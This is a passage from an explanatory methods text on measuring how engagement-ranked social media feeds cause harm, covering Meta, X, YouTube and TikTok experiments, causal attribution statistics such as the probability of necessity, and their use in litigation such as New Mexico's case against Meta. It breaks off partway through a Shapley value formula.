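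*Untrustworthy sources on Facebook and Instagram in 2020* (Bergeron-Boutin, Nyhan and colleagues, 2026), the newest of these papers, describes a trial that cut exposure to sources that repeatedly published misinformation by about 70%, without measurable effects on attitudes. A commentary by a misinformation researcher, UTS's *Meta-backed research finds exposure to untrustworthy social media is rare* (2026), notes that the trial had nearly 16,000 participants and changed their feeds very little. On Facebook, it removed about three of the 250 posts that a user viewed each day. The trial therefore provides little evidence about the effect of the other 247.

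### Meta's emergency changes

During the trial of date order, which ran from 24 September to 23 December 2020, Meta made 63 temporary "break-glass" changes to Facebook's ranking to limit false claims of voter fraud. Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024), in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, objected that Guess and colleagues had not reported these changes, which altered the feed that date order was compared with.

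Using a separate set of Meta's data, Bagchi and colleagues found that untrustworthy outlets' share of news views fell by around 24% after the election. Guess and colleagues had reported that the share of untrustworthy content was 40.9% lower in the ranked feed than in the date-ordered one. A rough calculation shows how much the emergency changes could matter:

1. Set the share in the date-ordered feed at 100. The share in the ranked feed is then about 59.
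2. If the emergency changes had lowered that share by 24% throughout the trial, it would otherwise have been 59 ÷ 0.76, or about 78.
3. The ordinary ranked feed would then have had 22% less untrustworthy content than date order, instead of 41% less.

The true correction could be smaller or larger. The changes affected only part of the trial, the two teams defined untrustworthy content differently, and a surge of election misinformation may have hidden some of the changes' effect.

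The objection mainly concerns what people saw, but it also limits the finding on attitudes. Guess and colleagues compared a feed in date order with one that Meta had partly cleaned up, so an ordinary Facebook feed might have polarized people more than the date-ordered feed did. The same problem affects the 2026 trial of untrustworthy sources, whose control group also used the cleaned-up feed.

According to Courthouse News, Meta funded the 2020 study and supplied 12 co-authors but had no right to approve the paper before publication. Tech Policy Press' *A primer on the Meta 2020 US election research studies* adds that Meta was closely involved in choosing the questions and methods. Academic control over the text doesn't remove the problem Bagchi and colleagues raised. Although the researchers had registered their plans in advance, Meta could change its ranking during the trial without registering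 the change.

### Re-ranking the feed in the user's browser

Researchers can also change a feed without the platform's help. In Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2025), *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, 1,256 users of X installed a browser extension, a small program that can alter a web page before the user sees it. The researchers' 2024 preprint, *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization*, explains how it worked:

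1. When a user opened the feed, the extension intercepted the posts and sent them to the researchers' server.
2. A language model checked each political post for eight attitudes, such as hostility to the other party or support for undemocratic practices. A post with at least four of them counted as hostile.
3. For some users, the server moved hostile posts far down the feed. For others, it inserted extra hostile posts at random positions in the feed.
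4. The extension displayed the new order. The delay of about three seconds was the same for everyone, including the control groups.

After three days of observation and a week of altered feeds, users shown fewer hostile posts felt 2.11 degrees warmer toward the opposing party than their control group, on a scale from 0 to 100. The 95% confidence interval, the range of effects reasonably compatible with the data, was 0.15 to 4.06. Users shown more hostile posts felt 2.48 degrees colder (0.17 to 4.79). The opposite results make it more believable that the posts had an effect, but the wide intervals leave its size uncertain. Users shown fewer hostile posts also reported about five points less anger while scrolling, on a 100-point scale, but the survey after the trial found no significant difference in emotions.

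This result is compatible with the one from Facebook. Piccardi and colleagues reduced exposure to hostile posts by 91%, whereas showing posts in date order changes many things at once. Some of those changes, such as more political content and less uncivil language, could have opposite effects.

*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) used the same technique for longer. It assigned 9,386 people to their usual feeds or to one of five alternatives on Facebook, Reddit and X, for up to six months around the 2024 US election. One alternative promoted posts showing qualities such as compassion and reasoning, and another added news from credible sources. Across all five, affective polarization fell by 0.027 standard deviations, including a 1.5-degree drop in the gap between people's ratings of the two parties. The alternatives had no effect on well-being or support for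 partisan violence, and people reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms.

An effect of 0.027 is close to the smallest that the 2020 trial could reliably detect, so the two findings are compatible. The extension worked only on desktop computers, which probably reduced the measured effect because most people use social media mainly on their phones.

### Turning X's ranking on and off

Most trials take ranking away from people who are used to it. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X’s feed algorithm*, also did the reverse. In the summer of 2023, they randomly assigned 4,965 active American users of X to its ranked feed or its date-ordered feed for about seven weeks. Before the trial, 1,206 of them had been using date order and 3,759 the ranked feed. The table gives the effects of a switch in standard deviations, with 95% intervals:

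| Outcome | Turning ranking on | Turning ranking off |
|---|---|---|
| Engagement with X | +0.14 (0.03 to 0.25) | −0.06 (−0.12 to 0.01) |
| Conservative views on policy and current news | +0.12 (0.04 to 0.21) | +0.02 (about −0.03 to 0.06) |
| Partisanship and affective polarization | No significant effect | No significant effect |

(The interval for turning ranking off in the second row is a calculation from the published estimate and P value.)

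Among people who started with a feed in date order, 25.2% of those who were switched to the ranked feed called the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, compared with 19.6% of those who stayed on date order. Switching people from the ranked feed to date order had no comparable effect.

A significant effect in one group and a non-significant effect in the other are not enough to show that the two effects differ. If turning ranking off reversed the effect of turning it on, it should have shifted political views by −0.12. The estimate was +0.02, a gap of 0.14. Based on the published figures, the 95% interval for that gap is about 0.05 to 0.24, so chance is unlikely to explain it. For engagement, the same calculation gives a gap of about 0.08 with an interval that includes zero, so the evidence that those effects differ is weak.

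However, the trial did not randomize which feed people had used beforehand. Users of date order were slightly older and more educated, and they had actively chosen that setting. Gauthier and colleagues adjusted for such differences and still found unequal effects, but they acknowledge that an unmeasured trait, such as a desire for control, could explain some of the gap.

### Why a short trial cannot undo years of exposure

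Gauthier and colleagues suggest that ranking has lasting effects because it influences whom people follow. Among users who began on date order, 11.7% of those switched to the ranked feed followed a conservative account by the end, compared with 8.0% of those who stayed on date order. If the switched users had gone back to date order, the share of posts from conservative accounts in their feeds would have been 9 percentage points higher (2.6 to 15.5). People who turned the ranking off kept following the same accounts.

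A date-ordered feed can still contain the results of earlier ranking. If a viewer follows six dieting accounts that the app once recommended, sorting by date will not remove their posts. A trial that switched her to date order would compare two ways of ordering posts from accounts that engagement ranking had helped her choose. It would therefore underestimate the effect of never having had engagement ranking.

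Stray and colleagues think six months was probably long enough to capture the full response, because industry experience suggests that users adjust to ranking changes within about three months. That may be true of time spent on an app, but it's weaker evidence about beliefs formed over a decade, and an eating disorder may continue long after the videos have gone. Taking a feed away tests whether people recover without it, which is a poor way to find out whether the feed caused the harm, just as asking smokers to stop for seven weeks would be a poor way to find out whether smoking causes cancer.

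A better test of first exposure would assign new users to ranked or date-ordered feeds when they join and follow those users for years. Turning ranking on for people who have avoided it comes closer to this test than turning ranking off, but those people have still seen posts written for an audience that ranking helped to create.

### Comparing the posts that each ranking selects

Researchers can learn what ranking adds to a feed without changing anyone's feed. For *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (2025), Milli, Carroll and colleagues studied 806 Twitter users in February 2023. They collected the first 10 tweets that engagement ranking would have shown each user and the 10 most recent tweets from accounts that user followed. The users then rated all the tweets in random order.

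Compared with date order, engagement ranking selected tweets that expressed more anger (by 0.47 standard deviations) and more hostility toward the reader's political opponents (by 0.24). Readers felt worse about those opponents afterwards (by 0.17). They slightly preferred the ranked tweets overall, but among political tweets they preferred those from the date-ordered list. All these differences were statistically significant.

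This is evidence against the common defence that a feed only gives people what they want. It isn't conclusive, because survey answers may be no better a guide to what people want than clicks are.

Milli and colleagues built a third list from the 10 tweets each user most wanted to see. It contained less anger and less partisan content than the engagement-ranked list. But most of the drop in partisan content came from showing fewer tweets from the other side, and hostility toward the reader's opponents stayed about the same. The list drew on only about 20 tweets per user, half of them chosen by engagement ranking, so a platform with millions of posts might get a different result.

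The users rated each tweet immediately, so the study measured their first reactions, not whether they felt differently a week later. The date-ordered list also included tweets from accounts that earlier ranking had led them to follow.

### Accounts run by software

A user may watch many extreme videos because she looks for them or because the recommender suggests them. Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues (2024), in *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube’s recommender system using counterfactual bots*, used automated accounts to separate these explanations. Some bots copied what real people had watched. Others chose videos from YouTube's recommendations by a fixed rule, to show what a user would see if she left the choice to the software.

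On average, the bots that relied only on recommendations watched less partisan content than the real users had, and the difference was greatest for users who watched a lot of partisan content. When a bot with a partisan history switched to moderate videos, the recommendations beside the video stopped reflecting that history after about 30 videos, while the homepage changed more slowly. Hosseinmardi and colleagues concluded that what people watched had mostly reflected their own preferences, at least since YouTube changed its software in 2019.

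There is good evidence against the claim that YouTube was pulling typical viewers toward partisan extremes at that time. But a bot can't be persuaded, become anxious or start a diet. The real viewing histories may also reflect tastes that people acquired from earlier recommendations. If a feed led someone to search for dieting videos, a bot that copied her searches would make them look like her own preference.

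Researchers can also use bots to test whether a feed merely reflects popularity. *Systematic partisan content skews in TikTok during the 2024 US elections* compared the political videos that TikTok showed its bots with those they would have received if recommendations had depended only on visible measures, such as views, likes and shares. The comparison is limited because these measures leave out how long people watched, which the app also records.

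*Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects* (2025) describes an experiment in which researchers rebuilt part of YouTube's recommendation network so they could also observe people's choices. After each video, participants chose from four more. In one version, three of the four shared the political slant of the last video, and in the other, the four were evenly split. The effects on polarization were limited, but each person watched at most five videos in a single session.

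### Asking what would change a recommendation

Akpinar, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Counterfactual Metrics for Auditing Black-Box Recommender Systems for Ethical Concerns*, warn against judging a recommender only by its output, since someone who watches only dog videos may have a narrow feed because she likes dogs. They write a recommendation as A(D, τ), where A is the algorithm, D is the data from all users and τ is one user's own record. An auditor can change one of these inputs, hold the others fixed and see what happens to the recommendation.

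Their measure of *reachability* is the highest probability that the system will recommend a particular item *k* if the user changes at most B entries in her own record:

reachability of k = max P(A recommends k)

Suppose a viewer recovering from an eating disorder wants cooking videos instead of dieting ones. If changing up to 10 of her past ratings can't raise the chance of a cooking video above 2%, she has little control over her feed. A high chance would be worrying if the video were a dangerous diet clip and one small change, such as watching a similar clip to the end, were enough to bring it up.

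*Stability* concerns the influence of strangers. The auditor leaves the viewer's record alone, changes the data from at most B other users to give a new dataset D′, and looks for the largest resulting change in her recommendation:

stability score = max d(A(D, τ), A(D′, τ))

Here *d* measures how different two recommendations are, so a high score means the system is *unstable*. If 50 coordinated accounts could put the diet clip in her feed, the score would be high.

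Both measures describe the extreme case, which may be rare. Akpinar and colleagues note that an auditor could use averages instead. Both measures also cover only the next recommendation, although a harmful sequence may take months to develop. An outsider can estimate reachability with bots, whose records she controls. To measure stability, she has to retrain the system on altered data, which usually requires the company's cooperation.

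### Colleges and outages

Events sometimes create a useful comparison without an experiment. Facebook opened to American colleges at different times, and *Social Media and Mental Health* (Braghieri, Levy and Makarin, 2022) combined those dates with student surveys, using a method called difference-in-differences. Suppose the share of students with depression rises from 20% to 25% at a college that gets Facebook, and from 20% to 23% at one that is still waiting. The estimated effect of Facebook is 5 − 3 = 2 percentage points, assuming that depression would otherwise have risen by the same amount at both colleges.

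Braghieri and colleagues found that Facebook's arrival worsened students' mental health. In *Using social media may be hazardous to your mental health*, an article about the study, Todesco (2022) reports that depression rose by 9% and generalized anxiety disorder by 12%, likely because students compared themselves unfavourably with other students.

The finding is often relevant to arguments about social media, but it isn't evidence about engagement ranking. As *thefacebook and mental health trends* (2023) points out, the early site had profiles and friends but no feed of content. If the site made students ill, ranked posts were not the cause.

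*Fanning the Flames of Hate* (Karsten Müller and Carlo Schwarz, 2021) found that when anti-refugee sentiment on Facebook was high, attacks on refugees in Germany rose more in towns with heavier social media use than in otherwise similar towns. Müller and Schwarz used internet and Facebook outages to test whether this link was causal, since an outage removes access for reasons unrelated to local hostility. The study measured violence directly, but an outage cuts off the whole platform, so this method can't isolate the effect of ranking.

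### When one user's feed affects another user

An individual trial assumes that one person's result doesn't depend on which feed other people have. On a social network it often does.

Suppose the app in the diet case switches a random 1% of users to a feed in date order. Their injury rate falls only from 500 to 470 per 100,000, because their friends still send them the diet and makers still produce clips about it. If the app switched everyone, makers would lose interest and the rate would fall to 400.

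| Who gets date order? | Injuries per 100,000 users on date order | Fewer than under ranking |
|---|---|---|
| 1% of users | 470 | 30 |
| Everyone | 400 | 100 |

The small trial correctly measures the effect of moving one person to date order while everyone else keeps the ranked feed, so its figure of 30 is not an estimate of how many injuries the company could prevent by redesigning the app.

Stray and colleagues expect their rankings to work better if a platform adopts them for everyone, since less polarized users would share less polarizing posts and makers would adapt. That is plausible, but they say their design could not test it. A full redesign could also help less than a small trial suggested. If everyone had date order, for example, makers might post the same diet clip ten times a day to stay near the top.

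One way to capture users' effects on one another is to randomize whole communities, such as schools or towns. Facebook's spread across colleges had a similar advantage because each student body gained access together. But randomizing 50 schools provides far less statistical information than randomizing 50,000 unconnected users, and students in different schools still share videos with one another.

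### Attitudes are easier to measure than injuries

Most of the randomized trials described here measured political attitudes, and none counted diagnosed illnesses or attacks. Serious injuries are rare, so detecting a change in their rate takes far more participants than detecting a change in attitudes, which everyone can report. A trial needs about 70,000 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 500 to 400 injuries per 100,000 users at the usual 5% significance level, and about 840,000 in each group to detect a fall from 500 to 470. Even the trial by Stray and colleagues had only 9,386 participants across all its groups.

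A change in attitude isn't necessarily a harm. Users whom X's ranking made more conservative were not worse off for that reason alone. An investigator trying to link colder feelings about the other party to violence needs separate evidence that those feelings change what people do. Stray and colleagues reduced polarization slightly but found no significant change in support for partisan violence, so a change in one doesn't establish a change in the other.

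Averages can also hide severe harm to a few people. If a feed makes one user in a hundred worse off by three standard deviations and does not affect the rest, the average effect is 0.03 standard deviations, about the limit of what the 2020 trial could detect. Exposure to untrustworthy sources is similarly uneven. UTS reports that 23% of Facebook accounts received nearly 80% of that content in 2020. Bergeron-Boutin and colleagues analyzed highly exposed users separately and found no effect, but their estimates for this group were less precise.

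In a useful trial for the diet case, researchers would remove dieting videos from some feeds and, with the users' consent, follow their medical records. They would look especially closely at users who already feel bad about their bodies, because a null result for the average user would be weak evidence about this group.

### Who has the data

A platform can randomly assign millions of accounts to different feeds and record exactly what each one received. Companies already run such tests for their own purposes. Milli and colleagues cite internal experiments at Twitter in which ranking posts by engagement led people to spend more time on the platform than showing them in chronological order. A company may therefore already have much of the evidence about its own ranking before anyone outside asks for it.

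Independent researchers have to depend on volunteers and on what the platform allows. Gauthier and colleagues could run their trial because X let users choose between two feeds, but they had to rely on most participants' own reports of which feed they had used. About 85% said they had kept to their assigned feed most or all of the time. The sample was also too small to test reliably whether some kinds of users reacted more strongly than others.

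Researchers can also lose the access they need to study a feed. Bagchi and colleagues wrote in 2024 that Facebook had not updated the dataset they used since 2022, and that the public still did not know the timing and effects of most of the 63 emergency changes. They argued for independent access to data and disclosure of major ranking changes. Laws such as the European Union's Digital Services Act could support both if regulators enforce them. Meta ended third-party fact-checking in the United States in April 2025, so researchers can no longer repeat the trial of untrustworthy sources there in its original form.

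An investigator who can make only one request of a company should ask for the results of its past randomized tests and a dated log of changes to the ranking. Without the log, she can't tell which feed the control group had.

### Choosing a design

| Question | Suitable design | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Which posts does ranking show a user that date order would not? | Collect both lists for the same user and compare them | Doesn't measure lasting effects on the user |
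| Do recommendations push viewers toward a kind of content, or do viewers seek it out? | Automated accounts that copy real users or follow recommendations | Bots don't react as people do, and past recommendations may have shaped the users they copy |
| How much can a user, or a group of strangers, change what she receives? | Tests of reachability and stability | Stability usually requires the company's help |
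| Does less of one kind of post change how people feel or act? | Random re-ranking through a browser extension | Small samples of volunteers, often on desktop computers only |
| What happens if a current user moves to date order? | A random switch while other users keep the ranked feed | Earlier ranking still influences the feed |
| What does ranking do to someone who starts using it? | Random assignment of new users, or turning ranking on for users of date order | New users take years to follow, and people who chose date order may be unusual |
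| What would happen if everyone's feed changed? | Random assignment of whole communities | Few communities to compare, with links between them |
| Did the arrival or loss of a whole platform change the rate of illness or violence? | Staggered launches or outages | Can't separate ranking from the rest of the platform |

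## Moving from population figures to one person's case

Suppose a company ran the ideal trial and counted 500 diet injuries per 100,000 users under engagement ranking and 400 in date order. The trial would show that ranking adds 100 injuries per 100,000 users, but not whether it injured any particular one of the 500, because each of them used only one version of the feed and nobody saw how they would have fared on the other. If one of them sues, the company will still ask her to prove that ranking caused her injury.

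### Three figures that people confuse

The *risk ratio* is the risk of injury with the system divided by the risk in the comparison case. Here it is 500 ÷ 400 = 1.25, so ranking raises the risk by a quarter.

The *attributable fraction* is the number of excess cases as a share of all the cases that occurred:

attributable fraction = (500 − 400) ÷ 500 = 20%

The risk ratio alone gives the same answer, since 1 − 1 ÷ 1.25 is also 20%.

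The *probability of necessity* is the chance that a particular harmed person would have escaped the harm without the system. The term comes from Judea Pearl, of the Halpern-Pearl definition. Let R be 1 if a user's feed is ranked and 0 if it is in date order, and let H be 1 if she suffers an injury. Then:

PN = P(H would be 0 if R were 0 | R = 1, H = 1)

The terms to the right of the bar describe what happened (she had the ranked feed and got hurt), and the term to the left describes what would have happened if her feed had been in date order. This is the but-for test expressed as a probability, so it can be zero even for a feed that did cause an injury, if another app would have caused the same injury an hour later.

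If 20% of the injuries are excess cases, it does not follow that there is a 20% chance the feed was responsible for any one user's injury. *Causal inference based on counterfactuals*, a methods article for epidemiologists, calls it a common fallacy to confuse this share, the attributable fraction, with the probability that an exposure caused one person's illness.

### The same totals with different victims

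Each user belongs to one of four types. She gets hurt only under ranking, only in date order, either way, or not at all. A trial counts injuries in each group, but it can't sort people into types, and many mixtures produce the same counts:

| Per 100,000 users | Hurt only under ranking | Hurt only in date order | Hurt either way | Probability of necessity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ranking protects no one | 100 | 0 | 400 | 20% |
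| Ranking protects 30 people | 130 | 30 | 370 | 26% |
| Ranking protects 200 people | 300 | 200 | 200 | 60% |
| Ranking protects everyone whom date order would hurt | 500 | 400 | 0 | 100% |

In every row, 500 people are hurt under ranking and 400 under date order. So the feed could have caused anywhere from 100 to 500 of the injuries, and the probability of necessity for a randomly chosen injured user is between 20% and 100%.

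Pearl's bounds state this for any pair of risks. If p₁ is the risk with the system and p₀ the risk in the comparison case, then:

(p₁ − p₀) ÷ p₁ ≤ PN ≤ (1 − p₀) ÷ p₁

Both bounds lie between 0 and 1. When the system raises the risk, the lower bound is the attributable fraction. The upper bound holds because the people the system hurt are all among those who would have been unhurt without it, so they can't outnumber that group. For a rare injury, this limit has no effect, because 99,600 of every 100,000 users would be unhurt in date order. It matters more for common problems. If 60% of teenagers slept badly with an app and 50% without it, the probability of necessity would lie between 17% and 83%.

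Getting a single figure requires assuming that the system protects no one, which reduces the range to its lower end, 20% in the diet case. This assumption is fairly plausible for a dangerous diet clip. Ranking might spare a few users, but it's hard to believe that it spares hundreds. The assumption is much less plausible for a whole app and an outcome such as depression, because the same app may make one teenager miserable and give another her only friends.

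Data can sometimes refute the assumption. Suppose ranking raised injuries from 200 to 350 among younger users and lowered them from 200 to 150 among older ones. The totals are still 400 and 500, but ranking must have protected at least 50 older users and injured at least 150 younger ones. The lower bound for all 500 injured users rises from 20% to 30%.

### Injuries that would have come later

The epidemiologists Sander Greenland and James Robins have warned since the late 1980s that the attributable fraction can understate how many cases an exposure caused, even if the exposure protects no one. An exposure may bring forward an illness that a person would have developed anyway, and a count of cases at the end of the study does not show this.

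*Years of Life Lost due to exposure* shows the problem with four people. A and B are exposed to something dangerous, and each has an unexposed twin. A dies during the study, A's twin dies later in the study, and B and B's twin survive. Half of each group has died, so the risk ratio is 1 and the attributable fraction is zero. Yet the exposure shortened A's life, so it contributed to the only death among the exposed. According to the article, a Cox model, a standard statistical method that accounts for when people die, doesn't fully solve the problem.

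According to *Causal inference based on counterfactuals*, courts count an exposure as a cause if, without it, the harm would have happened later or not at all. Suppose ranking protected no one, and 150 of the 400 users who would have been injured under date order were injured several months sooner because of ranking. If bringing an injury forward counts as harm, ranking harmed those 150 users plus the 100 who would otherwise not have been injured, which is half of the 500 injured users. The annual totals would still give an attributable fraction of 20%.

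### The rule that the risk must double

In most civil cases, a claimant has to show that her account is more likely than not to be true, meaning a probability above 50%. The attributable fraction exceeds 50% when the risk ratio exceeds 2, so some American courts use a risk ratio above 2 as a rule of thumb for whether a claimant has met this standard.

*Cook v. United States* (1982) concerned people who developed Guillain-Barré syndrome, a nerve disorder, after a swine flu vaccination. Schachtman Law's *Courts and Commentators on the Use of Relative Risks*, a lawyer's list of such rulings, quotes the court as saying that a risk more than twice that of unvaccinated people meant "a greater than 50% chance" that the vaccine was responsible, which satisfied the claimant's burden of proof. In 1994, the first edition of the *Reference Manual on Scientific Evidence*, a guide for federal judges, also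 linked the risk ratio to the 50% standard. Schachtman Law recounts that defence lawyers quickly used this link to argue that claimants *needed* a ratio above 2.

The claimants' version of the rule is sound, but the defendants' version isn't. The attributable fraction is a lower bound on the probability of necessity, so a ratio of 2.5 puts that probability at 60% or more for a typical claimant. A ratio of 1.25 puts it at 20% or more, so it could still be 70%. *Epidemiological evidence in law*, a comment on a South Korean Supreme Court decision about smokers with lung cancer, likewise concludes that a ratio above 2 can prove causation on the balance of probabilities if nothing sets the claimant apart from the people studied, but that a ratio below 2 does not by itself settle the matter. *Epidemiological evidence in proof of specific causation*, which follows Greenland, argues that such proof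 requires a doubled risk only under restrictive biological assumptions that nobody knows to be true.

Schachtman Law replies that such objections may be correct but that the burden of proof stays with the claimant. If an exposure affects some people much more than others, researchers can study the more affected group separately, and that group's risk ratio then becomes the relevant one. Schachtman Law is right about the burden of proof, since a claimant who has only a ratio of 1.25 has not shown that her injury was probably due to the feed. But the company can't use the same ratio to prove that there is an 80% chance its feed was harmless to her. Some courts have also not accepted the rule. In 1999, an appeals court rejected a trial court's use of it in litigation over the Three Mile Island nuclear accident.

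### Zachary Ward's estimates for New Mexico

New Mexico presented figures of this kind to a judge in its case against Meta, which the state largely won in August 2026. Zachary Ward, an assistant professor of health decision sciences at Harvard, testified for the state. The New Mexico First Judicial District Court's *Findings of Fact, Conclusions of Law, and Judgment, Order, and Decree* (2026) records his estimate that 1 in 10 children aged 11 to 17 in New Mexico had at least one mental health concern that they would not have had without social media. These children made up 21% of those with any concern. The two figures imply that nearly half of all children in that age group had at least one concern (0.10 ÷ 0.21 ≈ 0.48).

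Ward gave separate estimates for particular problems:

| New Mexico students with this problem | Share who would not have had it but for social media |
|---|---|
| Symptoms of depression | 26% |
| Symptoms of anxiety | 20% |
| Less than eight hours' sleep | 15% |
| At least one risk factor for suicide | 22% |
| Disordered eating (middle school only) | 40% |

He put the share at 45% for girls with disordered eating, according to KANW's *New Mexico Department of Justice rests case in second phase* (2026).

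His data came from the state's 2023 Youth Risk and Resiliency Survey and from medical literature, where he gave priority to studies with strong designs. He adjusted for the confounders that the survey had recorded, meaning factors that affect both the exposure and the outcome. For example, violence at home could make a teenager depressed and also increase her phone use. He couldn't adjust for confounders that the survey didn't ask about, and a survey from a single year is poor evidence of whether heavy use or low mood came first.

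Meta's experts focused on this weakness. *Meta expert disputes New Mexico testimony on social media mental health causation* (Dinzeo and Swift, 2026) reports that Justin McCrary, an economist who teaches law at Columbia, called Ward's findings correlational, not causal. According to *Social Media Not Proven To Harm Mental Health, Judge Told* (Salvatore, 2026), a statistics expert for Meta said the state's key witness had ignored other explanations for the rise in teenagers' mental health conditions, such as wider access to care. That is a serious objection to an argument from rising diagnoses, but a weaker one to a comparison of students who all answered the same survey in the same year.

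The judge found Ward's analysis reasonable and consistent with other testimony, and McCrary's presentation of the data incomplete. In a separate federal case, another judge tentatively barred McCrary from testifying about causation, according to MLex's *Meta loses bid to block US states’ damages expert* (2026). Neither ruling removes the statistical problem. If a factor the survey missed accounted for half of the excess cases, Ward's 21% would fall to about 10%. Pearl's lower bound does not correct for this, because it allows for uncertainty about who was harmed and who was spared but assumes the measured effect is correct.

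Ward also moved from an attributable fraction to a statement about individual children. When he testified about sleep, he treated "the attributable fraction" and the proportion of children who would otherwise have slept enough as the same number. They are the same only if social media protects no one. The judge found that it helps people from marginalised groups to find supportive communities, and Meta's lawyers argued that millions of teenagers enjoy its apps "with positive benefits", as quoted in Kiowa County Press' *New Mexico AG seeks nearly $1 billion payment from Meta*. Meta's argument is a good reason not to close its apps, but if those benefits keep some children well, more children were harmed than Ward's figures suggest. For example, if social media harmed 13 of every 100 children and protected 3, the net effect would be 10, the same as if it had harmed 10 and protected none.

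The 21% also describes all children with a concern, including any who didn't use social media. The share would be higher for users, because all the excess cases would be among them. If 80% of the children with a concern were users, the attributable fraction for users would be 21 ÷ 80, or about 26%.

### "Social media" is not one company

Ward compared New Mexico with a hypothetical version of the state that had no social media, rather than one that lacked only Instagram and Facebook. A Meta spokesperson complained that the state was ignoring "the hundreds of other apps teens use daily". A 2024 Pew survey that the court cited found that 73% of American teenagers used YouTube every day, 57% used TikTok, 50% used Instagram and 20% used Facebook.

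If Meta's apps had closed and teenagers had spent the time on TikTok instead, many of the children in Ward's 21% might have had the same problems. Closing the diet app likewise had only a small effect, because its users moved to a rival. The share attributable to Meta alone could therefore be far below 21%, and we can't tell how far from Ward's figures. Jean Twenge, another of the state's experts, testified that Meta's platforms specifically were a substantial contributing factor. Educators told the court that Instagram caused more trouble in their schools than other apps. This testimony is evidence that Meta contributed, but it doesn't establish Meta's share.

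Nor do the figures isolate the effect of engagement ranking, because Ward's comparison removes everything else about social media too.

### Enough for a state, too little for most children

A state that has to pay for counsellors and clinics needs to know how many extra children are ill, not which ones. If Ward's estimate is right, a district with 10,000 children aged 11 to 17 has about 1,000 with a concern they would not otherwise have had. Even if social media harmed 1,300 and protected 300, the district would have the same 1,000 extra children to treat. The budget depends on this net figure, so uncertainty about which children were harmed or protected doesn't weaken the claim. The judge wrote that he would have found a public nuisance even without these percentages.

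Meta's lawyers argued that cases of bullying, sexual extortion or depression were individual harms, not a public nuisance. Individual claims would have to meet the 50% threshold. Suppose 1,000 children with a mental health concern all used social media, social media protected no one, and each child sued separately, relying only on the 21% figure. Social media would be a but-for cause in 210 of the cases. But all 1,000 children would lose, because the chance that it was a but-for cause in any one child's case would be only 21%.

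With an attributable fraction of 60%, all 1,000 would win, including 400 who would have had their problems even without social media. A threshold applied to identical evidence gives everyone the same result, so it's bound to be wrong about many of them.

None of Ward's reported shares exceeds 50%, although the 45% for girls with disordered eating comes close. If social media had prevented disordered eating in six other girls for every 100 who developed it, it would have caused 51 of those 100 cases. A girl who relied on this argument would need evidence that social media had prevented those six cases.

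### Evidence about one person

A claimant can do better by comparing herself with people who resemble her. *Causal inference based on counterfactuals* says that the sample behind an estimate should match the individual in history of exposure and in other risk factors. Suppose the diet trial recorded, before assigning anyone a feed, whether each user had already searched for diets:

| Users | Injuries under ranking | Injuries in date order | Risk ratio | Attributable fraction |
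|---|---|---|---|---|
| Had not searched for diets | 150 | 60 | 2.5 | 60% |
| Had searched for diets | 350 | 340 | 1.03 | 3% |
| All users | 500 | 400 | 1.25 | 20% |

The overall 20% describes neither group well. An injured user who had never searched for diets has at least a 60% chance of having been hurt by the ranking, even if the ranking protects no one. A user who had searched for them has a weak case unless she has other evidence.

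Evidence helps only if it is more common among people whom the feed hurt than among people who would have been hurt anyway. Proof that a user watched the diet clip ten times is weak evidence if users who were already looking for a diet watched it as often, though it may impress a jury. The order of events is more useful. App logs could show that the clip reached her in March and that she first searched for diets in April. They could also show whether any account she followed had posted the diet, in which case a date-ordered feed might have shown it to her too.

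Doctors who assess occupational disease have long combined group figures with personal histories in this way. *Methods to recognize work-related cancer in workplaces, the general population*, which describes practice in Norway, reports that some insurers accept a cancer as work-related if the exposure doubles the risk. But someone still has to establish whether the worker's exposure was large enough and whether the cancer appeared after a plausible delay, often 15 to 25 years or more. For the diet, the equivalent would be checking how much weight she lost after seeing the clip and whether her symptoms began before then.

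Each trait added to the matching makes the comparison group more like the claimant but also smaller, until there is nobody left to compare her with. Each side can also look for the group whose numbers best support its case. The company could describe her as a teenager who had dieted before, and her lawyer as a teenager who had never searched for this diet, and both descriptions might be true. Researchers can reduce this problem by choosing the traits before they see the results.

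Personal history can also be ambiguous. In the Los Angeles trial over social media addiction, a 20-year-old woman known as KGM testified that she had been on the platforms "all day long" as a child and that this had made her depression worse (Huamani and Ortutay, 2026). Meta pointed to an abusive environment. If abuse alone would have left her just as ill, the probability of necessity for the worsening is zero. If the abuse made her more sensitive to what she saw online, she might have been much less ill without the apps, and the abuse would partly explain why they hurt her. To choose between these accounts, a court would want to know how her symptoms changed when her use changed but her situation at home did not.

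## Dividing the harm among several contributors

When two video platforms both showed a user the diet clip on the same evening, the platforms and the user all contributed to her injury. Most research on how much of an injury to attribute to each contributor uses one of two formulas, which give very different numbers for this case because they measure different things.

### How many changes before one party decides the outcome

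A party can be a cause of something without being decisive. Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame* (2004), turn this idea into a number:

degree of responsibility = 1 ÷ (N + 1)

N is the smallest number of other things that would have to change for this party's conduct to decide the outcome. A party that was not a cause gets 0.

Their main example is an election with 11 voters. If Mr B wins 6–5, any one of his supporters could have reversed the result alone, so N is 0 and each has a degree of 1. If he wins 11–0, five other people would have to switch sides before one voter's choice mattered, so each has a degree of 1/6. The same reasoning applies to the clip that needed 1,000 complete viewings to reach a wider audience and got 1,500. One viewing would have mattered only if 500 others had not happened, so each viewer has a degree of 1/501.

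The degree of responsibility depends on the causal model, as verdicts about causation do. If one feed showed her the clip at eight and the rival would have shown it at nine, the rival gets 0 because it was not a cause. The first feed gets 1 if we may hold fixed the fact that she never watched the clip on the rival. It gets 1/2 if we reject as unrealistic a case in which she watches the clip on neither feed, because without the first feed she would have watched it on the rival. Chockler and Halpern reach the same two answers, 1 and 1/2, for Suzy when she and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle and hers hits it first.

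### The Shapley value

The mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed his formula in 1953 for dividing the gains of people who cooperate. To divide a harm with it:

1. For every possible group of contributors, work out how much harm that group would produce without the others.
2. Put the contributors in some order and add them one at a time.
3. Assign to each the harm that their arrival adds.
4. Do this for every possible order and take the average.

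In symbols, with n contributors, the share of contributor i is

Σ [s! × (n − s − 1)! ÷ n!] × [v(S with i) − v(S)]

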